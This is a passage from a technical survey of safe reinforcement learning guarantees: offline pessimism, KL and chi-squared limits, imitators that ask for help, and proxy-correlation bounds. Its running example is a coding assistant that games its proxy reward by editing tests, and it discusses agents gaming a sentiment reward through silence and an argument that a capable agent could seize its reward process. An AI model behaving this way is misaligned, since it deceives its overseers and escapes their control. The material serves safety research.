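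They tested the effect of mistakes on simulated grasping tasks, using equal amounts of expert data and data from a noisier expert with failed attempts. These are the success rates:

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
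| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

When the policy that collected the data was worse, the final policy was much better, because the system learned from the failures what to avoid and how to recover. Tuning, which used only the recorded data, also mattered. Without it, CQL was often no better than behavioral cloning.

The theory supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker evidence. Kumar and colleagues derive a bound on the loss that grows with the square root of the task's length for offline reinforcement learning on noisy data, compared with the length itself for cloning. But at the setting they choose, their bound exceeds 1, the largest loss possible in their set-up.

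Noisy data has a safety drawback, because a dataset can show that an action is harmful only if someone has already taken it. That is acceptable when the action is dropping an object in a simulator, but not when it is giving someone a dangerous drug.

### Copying the baseline where data is scarce

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) builds a performance floor from counts of how often each action appears in each state in the data. Its method, SPIBB, starts from a known baseline, the policy that collected the data. If an action appears fewer than $N_\wedge$ times in a state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for it. The new policy gives all the remaining probability to the best action that meets this threshold.

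Suppose the coding assistant's data contains plenty of reports and patches but too few edited tests. SPIBB keeps the probability of editing tests at 10% and shifts all the probability of reporting to patching, which rises to 90%. The true return rises from 0.3 to 0.8.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's return is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \text{estimated gain}.$$

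$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $V$ is the largest possible size of a return. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy performs than the baseline in a model built from the data.

The formula requires an enormous amount of data. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB in a 5-by-5 grid with four moves and $\gamma = 0.95$. If returns lie between −1 and 1 and $\delta$ is 5%, bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes about 33 million records of each move in each square where the policy may change. In practice they treat $N_\wedge$ as a setting to tune, and the evidence for safety at practical settings comes from experiments. Across 100,000 randomly generated datasets, SPIBB had a higher average return than the competing methods, both overall and over the worst 1% of runs.

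Later versions relax some of the requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* proves a performance floor when designers must estimate the baseline from the data, which is common when people made the recorded decisions. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the sharp threshold with a limit on change that loosens as uncertainty falls, so the system can take some risk on uncertain actions and still have a guarantee. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment to learn more from the same data.

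### A critic that compares with the data policy

SPIBB needs to count visits to each state, which is difficult when almost every state is new. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) obtains a performance floor for neural networks without counting. Its method, ATAC, trains two networks against each other. The critic learns Q-values that roughly fit the data and make the new policy look as bad as possible compared with the data policy. The actor then learns the policy that does best against this critic.

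The actor can always copy the data policy, which makes the difference exactly zero whatever the critic's Q-values are. Its best policy therefore scores at least zero. The critic's worst-case estimate never exceeds the true difference, so the true difference is also at least zero. This holds for every $\beta$, the weight on fitting the data. At $\beta = 0$, the critic does not use the recorded rewards, and ATAC only imitates the data policy.

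Ordinary pessimism maximizes the lowest plausible return, which doesn't guarantee a floor. Suppose the data is consistent with two possible worlds:

| Policy | Return in world 1 | Return in world 2 | Lowest return | Lowest difference from the data policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data policy | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| New policy | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

Ordinary pessimism picks the new policy and may lose 5 points. ATAC keeps the data policy.

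*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed how to compute a pessimistic value for a whole policy without assuming that the data covers everything. ATAC builds on that work, and with a well-chosen $\beta$ it also competes with any policy the data covers well. The shortfall in that guarantee shrinks with the cube root of the number of records, more slowly than the usual square root.

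In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, ATAC beat the data policy for values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10 on one dataset from a simulated hopping robot. But no method they tested, including ATAC, matched the data policy on eight datasets for a robotic hand, which came from human demonstrations or from policies trained to copy them. On one pen task, the data policy scored 208 and ATAC's best version scored 79. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the actor couldn't represent what the human demonstrators did. The proof assumes that it can, so the guaranteed floor can fail on realistic data.

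### Is pessimism the best use of the data?

Neutral and optimistic rules can be as sensible as pessimistic ones. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) consider a single choice among several actions, each with a fixed number of recorded tries. They prove that all three kinds of rule have nearly the same worst-case loss. They also prove that for any rule, there is a problem on which another reasonable rule does far better.

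Suppose one drug cured 600 of 1,000 patients and another cured all three who tried it. A pessimist picks the first drug and an optimist picks the second. If the second drug really cures 90%, the pessimist gives up a large benefit and, with no new data, never finds out.

Pessimism does well when the data includes many records of at least one good action. Optimism does well only when there are many records of every bad action, which is a harder condition to meet. Suppose 5 of 10 actions, chosen at random, have very many records and the others have one each. Xiao and colleagues' bound on the loss is then better for pessimism in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions, each rule does better about half the time.

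They also show that pessimism is nearly optimal if losses count for less on problems where the best action's value is hard to predict. Designers who want a policy nearly as good as any well-documented one have good reason to accept this weighting, but those looking for a rare breakthrough may not.

### Chi-squared penalties for language models

Training a language model on a fixed set of human comparisons, as DPO does, is offline learning. If the comparisons contain few responses of some kind, the training can badly overrate that kind. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang et al., 2024) shows that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Its method changes one line of DPO to penalize the chi-squared divergence from the reference model.

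KL and chi-squared divergence differ greatly for rare responses. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% produces only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, but about 100 units of chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared limit of 1 keeps the probability of a one-in-a-million response, whether a disaster or a discovery, to about one in 1,000, while a KL limit of one nat lets it reach 9.5%.

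Huang and colleagues prove that their method's shortfall against a comparison policy depends on how well the data covers that policy, rather than every possible policy, as with other pessimistic methods. So the method is still only guaranteed to compete with the best policy the data covers. If nobody judged a certain kind of brilliant answer, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to write it.

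### What an offline floor leaves out

An offline floor applies only to the recorded reward. Suppose the coding assistant's designers collect enough data on all three actions and record the proxy reward for each. SPIBB's policy will then always edit the test. The proxy return rises, so the floor holds, but the true return falls to −1. The extra data makes the result worse, because SPIBB had kept editing at 10% when edited tests were scarce in the data. A density-ratio limit of 2 would have kept the true return at −0.2 or above, even if no one had recorded the harm.

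Designers who can identify a harm in advance can record it separately from the reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, first train a policy to reduce a recorded safety cost, then to raise reward while keeping that cost under a limit. They also keep a KL limit relative to the data policy. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that ordinary safe policy improvement assumes the baseline is safe. They add a *shield*, which uses the data and a list of unsafe states to rule out actions that could lead to those states. In their experiments, the shield improved average and worst-case return, especially when data was scarce. Neither method protects against harms that designers haven't identified in advance.

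The guarantee can also fail, with probability at most $\delta$. Like the floors for trust-region updates, it covers only the average return, so it can miss harms too rare to appear in the records. A policy that always takes one action will run that action's hidden risks far more often than the data policy did.

Finally, the records describe the environment as it was when they were collected. If a new strain of a disease resists treatment B, the 10,000 old cases still make B look reliable. The pessimistic margin doesn't widen, because it depends on the number of records, not their age.

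## Agents that imitate a trusted person and ask for help

Nobody can write down a person's policy, so designers who want a person as their reference policy must train a model to imitate that person. A system can stay close to the imitation and still do things the person would never do. At least in theory, the system can restore the guarantee by asking the person for help, since a person can answer questions about situations that no dataset covers.

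### Close to the imitation, far from the person

Suppose a database administrator never deletes the only backup. A model trained on her past work cannot completely rule out the deletion, so it gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The KL divergence of her policy from the imitation is then −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has a KL of zero from it but an infinite KL from the administrator, because the agent sometimes deletes the backup and she never does.

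Cohen and colleagues use the same construction to prove that KL divergence has no triangle inequality. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, let the person $\tau$ never take some action, and let the imitation $\beta$ and the agent $\pi$ both take it with probability $\min(\varepsilon, 1)/2$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \beta) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \infty.$$

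Training an imitation makes only $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \beta)$ small, because the training data are the person's own actions. This divergence heavily penalizes a model that misses something the person does, but hardly penalizes one that gives a little probability to something she never does. An agent seeking reward can exploit that probability. If deleting the backup earned a high reward, the agent could make the deletion certain with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitation.

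### Reward-seeking after an unprecedented event

Cohen and colleagues prove that even careful imitation can leave an agent much to exploit. Their proof concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator based on *Solomonoff induction*. The imitator's hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the person's actions. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's starting weight, and the imitator updates the weights on what it observes. Its prediction $\xi$ is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

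Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, and suppose it happens now, after a history $h$. Let $U$ be the utility function that the agent maximizes, and let $v$ be any target below the best achievable value. Then some policy $\pi$ exceeds the target, and its KL from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \le \Delta \ln 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d.$$

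Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Adding up rewards takes a very short program, so $K(U)$ is small. The third term is the length of a number that tells the agent's search when it has found a good enough policy, and $d$ is the fixed length of the code for the search itself. (The published bound divides by log 2 where the proof supports multiplying, which for natural logarithms makes it about twice as loose.)

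The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that might describe the person. Write a second version that behaves identically until $E$ happens and from then on searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows it.
2. The second version is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
3. Until $E$ happens, both versions make the same predictions. No amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
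4. When $E$ happens, the altered programs together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and they all predict the reward-seeking policy. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

The last step limits the density ratio to $2^\Delta$, so a limit on that ratio relative to the imitator fails in the same way if it is at least that large. The argument doesn't depend on the person's actual habits. It also doesn't depend on how much longer the agent will run, because the agent needs to make the switch only once. The agent can even imitate the person until a suitable event occurs and save its whole KL budget for afterwards.

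The theorem shows only that a nearly optimal policy fits within the budget, so an agent that maximizes reward within that budget will do at least as well. This is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues think it plausibly does for a very capable agent, which could get the highest reward by seizing control of the process that assigns it.

How worrying the theorem is also depends on $\Delta$, which the paper doesn't estimate. Budgets of 10 and 20 nats correspond to about 14 and 29 bits, too few for almost any program in an ordinary programming language. A program of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, would need 693 nats. A tight lifetime budget would rule that out, but a per-action limit could easily allow it, because 693 nats spread over a million actions is about 0.0007 nats per action.

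### Why more data hardly helps

More data makes the imitation better in familiar situations. In the theorem, data matters only through its effect on $K(E)$. The simplest events tend to happen early, so the events that are still unprecedented later are more complicated. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new event in an adult's last month with the simplest new event in a baby's second month of life.

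The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come provably grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The proof only needs to consider events of the form "step $T$ arrives". Such an event is always unprecedented, and some very large numbers have very short descriptions. "A trillion" is hardly longer than "a billion", so a thousand times more data may allow almost no increase in the safe KL budget.

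The proposition gives no date for the event, and the next very simple number could be far beyond the agent's lifetime. The practical evidence is more persuasive. Developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets, but Cohen and colleagues point out that their cars still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time.

### Total variation distance is worse

Designers might limit total variation distance instead, but this measure does not depend on how unlikely the favoured action was under the reference policy. A limit of 0.01 lets an agent do something 1% of the time even if the reference policy never does it.

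Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the agent's utility function. This holds even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the person. When the utility function is flawed, these are often the most worrying actions.

In the coding assistant example, optimizing the proxy under a total variation limit of 0.1 moves 10 percentage points of probability from reporting problems to editing tests, which lowers the true return from 0.30 to 0.20. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 0.05 nats. Optimizing the proxy under a KL limit of that size instead raises the true return to 0.38, because most of the shifted probability goes to patching.

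### The silent teacher

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers then trained an agent to write the teacher's lines, with Mixtral as the reference policy. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

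With a fixed penalty per token, the agent either found a rewarding strategy and ignored the penalty, or never learned because the penalty was too strong. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

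The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher says nothing, the student tends to say nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are also short, so more of them fit into a conversation. The agents used much of their budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little more of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns.

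GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the better one. It also chose the more complex or unpredictable one.

| Comparison | More optimized agent judged better | More optimized agent judged more complex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When the researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens but kept the total KL budget the same, empty turns were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. The average KL per token fell, so a developer watching only that number would have thought the agents had moved closer to Mixtral.

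With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference policy would do only about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so they infer that the agents were further from real people than from Mixtral. But they couldn't measure the distance to real people directly.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitation toward simple, inhuman behaviour while diverging little from it. It doesn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is simple *because* it maximizes reward, since silence is simple whether or not it is rewarded. The experiment also didn't include an unprecedented event, vary the amount of training data or involve serious harm. Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, although its training objective is the one a Bayesian would choose.

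### An imitator that underestimates

The remedy comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps many models of the person and gives each a weight based on the evidence. It takes a model seriously if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all the models at least as likely as it, itself included. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives:

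$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{plausible models}} \nu(a \mid h).$$

If the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1. The imitator asks the person to act with the remaining probability. Here are three hypothetical models of a programmer whose program has just failed a test:

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report the problem | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
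| Patch the program | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Edit the test | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ask the programmer | – | – | – | 0.2 |

The imitator never edits the test, because one plausible model of the programmer never does. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three models and sometimes edit the test.

Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator as the reference policy for reinforcement learning. If the true policy $\mu$ of the person is among the plausible models, then $\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) \le \mu(a \mid h)$ for every action. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for any policy $\pi$,

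$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\nu_\alpha}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

Every policy within $b$ nats of the imitator is therefore within $b$ nats of the person. The proof doesn't need a triangle inequality. If the person would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, so a policy with a finite KL budget can never do it either.

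This works only if the true policy stays among the plausible models. The probability that it always does is at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in a million, 99% confidence requires an $\alpha$ of one in 100 million.

### How often the imitator asks

Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the imitator asks for help at step $t$, and let $|A|$ be the number of actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

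$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Since the sum is finite, the imitator can't keep asking at a constant rate forever, but it may never stop asking altogether. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ of asking at step $t$ would satisfy the theorem and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and the requests would continue after that.

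They also ran a small simulation in which the person recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the person chooses these features with probabilities that suit the client. Clients quit if the pattern of recommendations clearly stops matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the person. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on 1.5% of steps, and no client quit.

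The formal limit is far weaker than this result. If all the models start with equal weight, the right-hand side of the theorem is about $2 \times 10^{50}$ for the restaurant example.

A related theorem shows that events that are very unlikely when the person acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts. This is attractive because nobody has to list the dangerous events, and the theorem doesn't assume a limit on how bad they can be. But its bound is also very weak numerically. In the restaurant example, the bound on an event's probability under the imitator falls below 100% only if its probability under the person is less than about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$. The theorems show that safe imitation is possible without restarting the world after each mistake, and the simulation provides the evidence that it can be practical.

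### What the remedy costs

Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator for a realistic set of models, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it on language models. An ensemble of separately trained models might stand in for the set of plausible models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the ensemble covers every important possibility. The theory also makes the unrealistic assumption that one of the models describes the person exactly, and choosing $\alpha$ requires estimating that model's starting weight.

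Asking also takes human time. At a step where the imitator would ask with probability $\theta$, an agent that never asks has a KL divergence of at least $-\ln(1-\theta)$ from the imitator. If $\theta$ is 1% at each of 1,000 steps, avoiding every request adds about 10 nats of KL divergence. The agent must therefore also be allowed to stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues find the theorem that requests become rarer encouraging, but it covers an imitator acting alone. They don't prove that an agent optimizing for reward, which may steer into unfamiliar situations, would ask as rarely.

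Even a perfect version of this agent would face the limit on benefits that comes with any KL budget. Cohen and colleagues concede that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman intelligence, and they aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". Amplification could raise the limit by giving the person more help, but the agent would still have to stay close to what the assisted person might do.

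### A pessimistic agent that respects precedent

An earlier design drops the similarity guarantee. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply pessimism to the agent's model of the world instead of its model of a person. Their agent keeps the most likely world-models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, and then follows the policy with the best worst-case return:

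$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \,\in\, \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is this set of models and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$. A purely pessimistic agent would never explore, so it sometimes hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person. It does this when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do much better, or when the worst case of every available action is worth nothing.

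The theorem about Bayesian imitators shows that altered hypotheses make an open-minded imitator dangerous. The safety proof uses the same kind of hypothesis to show that a pessimistic planner is cautious. For any event $E$ that has never happened, the planner's hypotheses include a world identical to the real one except that all rewards stop forever once $E$ happens. No data can refute this hypothesis before then. If $\beta$ is high enough, the hypothesis stays in the set the planner considers, so any action that would cause $E$ is worth nothing in the worst case. The planner then chooses another action or asks the mentor.

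The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of the true world-model and $c_E$ is the weight of the altered world relative to the true one. Designers don't have to describe $E$. If the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the agent probably won't either.

With probability 1, the agent's expected return eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's to within any given margin, and the chance that it asks for help goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses between heads, worth 1, and tails, worth 0.5, by flipping a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's long-run share of heads stays above half, however high $\beta$ is. Over time, the density ratio between the agent's whole sequence of choices and the mentor's can grow without limit.

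But the theorem covers every sufficiently simple event, good or bad. Curing a disease for the first time is unprecedented, just as causing the first catastrophe is, so the same $\beta$ would probably stop the agent from doing either unless the mentor had done it first. The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among familiar kinds of outcomes.

Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that the agent could beat a person by a wide margin, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real and a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit them. This argument is in tension with the safety guarantee, which can require far more pessimism. If $c_E$ is one in a million and $w(\mu)$ is one in 1,000, holding the risk to 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be one in 100 billion, and an agent that cautious could count on far fewer patterns. The performance results also hold only in the limit,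 with no estimate of how long that takes, and the agent is impossible to compute in general.

### Delegating to an advisor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a stronger performance result by assuming more about the person. A *trap* is a situation from which an agent can never recover its long-term value. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward forever and the other ends all rewards. An agent that knows nothing about the buttons can't guarantee a good result, because it can't undo pressing the wrong one.

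Kosoy's agent can let an advisor act on its behalf. The advisor must meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- The advisor takes a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some fixed $\epsilon$.

The agent begins with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor. It draws one at random according to its current beliefs and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action must be safe, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it usually delegates to the advisor and learns from what the advisor does. The agent discards hypotheses that become too unlikely, because otherwise it could never take even a tiny risk.

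As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent's average reward comes within about $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ of the *optimal* policy's, up to a constant, while the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on this gap falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises only tenfold. Delegating every time wouldn't achieve this, because an advisor can meet both conditions and still perform poorly, for example by choosing at random when all actions are safe.

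An agent that imitates a trusted advisor and asks for help can avoid the cap on benefits that a similarity guarantee imposes. Suppose the advisor takes the best action 1% of the time. Once the agent learns which action is best, it can take it 100 times in a row, which gives a density ratio of $10^{200}$ and a KL of about 460 nats relative to the advisor. But the agent still cannot take an action that the advisor never takes, however good it is. If the advisor takes the best action only one time in a million, the bound on delegations is about 30,000 times as large as for an advisor who usually takes it.

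The safety condition is also strict. A person who makes a fatal mistake one time in a million doesn't qualify as an advisor, because the agent might take the mistake as proof that the action is safe and repeat it. A density-ratio limit would have kept the mistake rare. The state must also include everything relevant about the past, as in the example of the 40-bit password.

### Learning where every state is new

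Kosoy's theorem needs finitely many states and hypotheses. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows why some restriction is necessary. In general, an algorithm that doesn't ask constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But the rate of requests and the extra risk of catastrophe can both shrink to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless.

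*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent compares its current state with earlier ones and asks for help when none is similar. This lets it handle infinitely many states, as long as what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Its average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often.

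Newer guarantees compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee compares the two from wherever the agent has already ended up, so an agent stuck in an inescapable bad state could still count as successful. But the new agent can take a very long time to learn. With $n$ dimensions of similarity, the total loss over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Halving the average loss takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten.

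| Design | What the person must do | Promise | What limits the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL limit to a pessimistic imitator | Never do what the designers fear | At most $b$ nats from the person | The KL budget |
| Cohen and Hutter | Never cause a catastrophe | Eventually about the person's return or better | Most events need a precedent |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally in every state | Nearly optimal return | The person must sometimes take the best action |
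| Plaut and colleagues | Set the standard for both safety and reward | Average reward close to the person's | No promise of exceeding the person |

### Approximations for language models

Consensus sampling, which combines several generative models, is close to a workable pessimistic imitator. With $s = 1$ and a single round, the algorithm of Kalai and colleagues outputs each response with exactly the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. With the remaining probability, it gives no answer, whereas a pessimistic imitator would ask for help. It also uses an ensemble in place of the imitator's set of plausible models.

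A test of consensus sampling used three sources of images, one of which secretly encoded a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s = 2$ returned none across 30 prompts. With one round, it returned no picture at all for 37% of the prompts, but with four rounds it always returned a picture.

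The test was easy in one respect, because the two honest sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. Separately trained language models may overlap very little. Small disagreements also add up quickly. If a pessimistic imitator has a 1% chance of asking for help at each token, it has less than a 1% chance of finishing a 500-token answer without asking. Agreement is also weak evidence of safety when the models share a weakness. Kalai and colleagues expect consensus to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models.

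*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to reduce the number of refusals. If every round ends in a rejection, one version of its algorithm flips a coin to choose between giving no answer and returning one of the rejected responses. This weakens the guarantee. Suppose one of three models always gives an unsafe response that the other two never give. With $s = 2$ and one round, ordinary consensus sampling never returns that response, but this version returns it one time in six.

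Another approach is to make the reward model pessimistic and leave the imitation unchanged. In the experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while a policy trained on a pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty. Dropping the penalty removes its limit on benefits, but it also removes the tie to the reference policy. Safety then depends on whether the reward model gives low enough scores to the responses it would otherwise overrate.

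## Guarantees that assume something about the harm

A guarantee that covers every conceivable harm also limits every conceivable benefit. Designers who know something about the harm can use a narrower guarantee that limits the benefits less. For example, they may know that the proxy reward is roughly right in ordinary situations, or they may be able to specify the harms they want to prevent and let the system optimize everything else.

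### From a correlation to a guaranteed improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. They use the strength of that correlation, $r$, to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

Their guarantee limits changes in a policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

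$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

Comparing action probabilities state by state isn't enough, because small changes in action can lead to very different states. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases, a policy gives simulated diabetes patients slightly less insulin each time than the reference policy does. Its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. They prove that nearly every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee an improvement in true reward.

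Like CQL, they penalize the chi-squared divergence (the average density ratio, minus 1), but they apply it to occupancy measures. Let $g$ be the proxy's gain over the reference policy and $G$ the true reward's gain, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference. If the new policy never does anything that the reference never does, then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r},$$

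where $\chi^2$ is the divergence of $d_\pi$ from the reference policy's occupancy measure, $d_0$.

To prove this, we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus an error with mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The error can therefore account for at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$ of the proxy's gain, and the rest is $r$ times the true gain.

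The same inequality applies to the true reward, so limiting the divergence still caps the benefit at $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations above the reference policy's return.

### The favourable case and a tighter bound

The best case for this approach is a policy whose density ratio rises in a straight line with the proxy:

$$\frac{d_\pi}{d_0} = 1 + c\,\tilde Z,$$

where $\tilde Z$ is the proxy in standard deviations from its average. The chi-squared divergence is then $c^2$, the proxy gains $c$ standard deviations and the true reward gains $rc$. With $r = 0.6$ and a divergence of 0.25, the true reward rises by $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ standard deviations. (The density ratio can't be negative, so the proxy must never fall more than 2 standard deviations below its average.)

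Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees only about 0.17 standard deviations here. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, close this gap by asking which true reward would be worst for a given policy, among all rewards with correlation $r$. The true gain $G$ is then at least

$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

In the favourable case $g^2 = \chi^2$, so the second term vanishes and the bound gives exactly 0.3.

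The coding assistant's proxy has a correlation of about 0.41 with its true reward. These are the guaranteed returns for four policies, assuming that the designers also know the average and spread of the true reward under the reference:

| Report / patch / edit | Chi-squared | Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee | Liu and colleagues' guarantee | Actual true return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% / 60% / 20% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
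| 0% / 78% / 22% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0% / 100% / 0% | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 9.00 | −2.12 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The policy in the second row has the best guarantee of any policy. It raises the true return from 0.30 to 0.57, although it edits the test more than twice as often as the reference. Always patching has a far higher true return, but its guarantee is poor because the designers can't rule out a different true reward with the same average, spread and correlation with the proxy as the actual one. That reward would be 0.07 for reporting, 0.11 for patching and 2.22 for editing.

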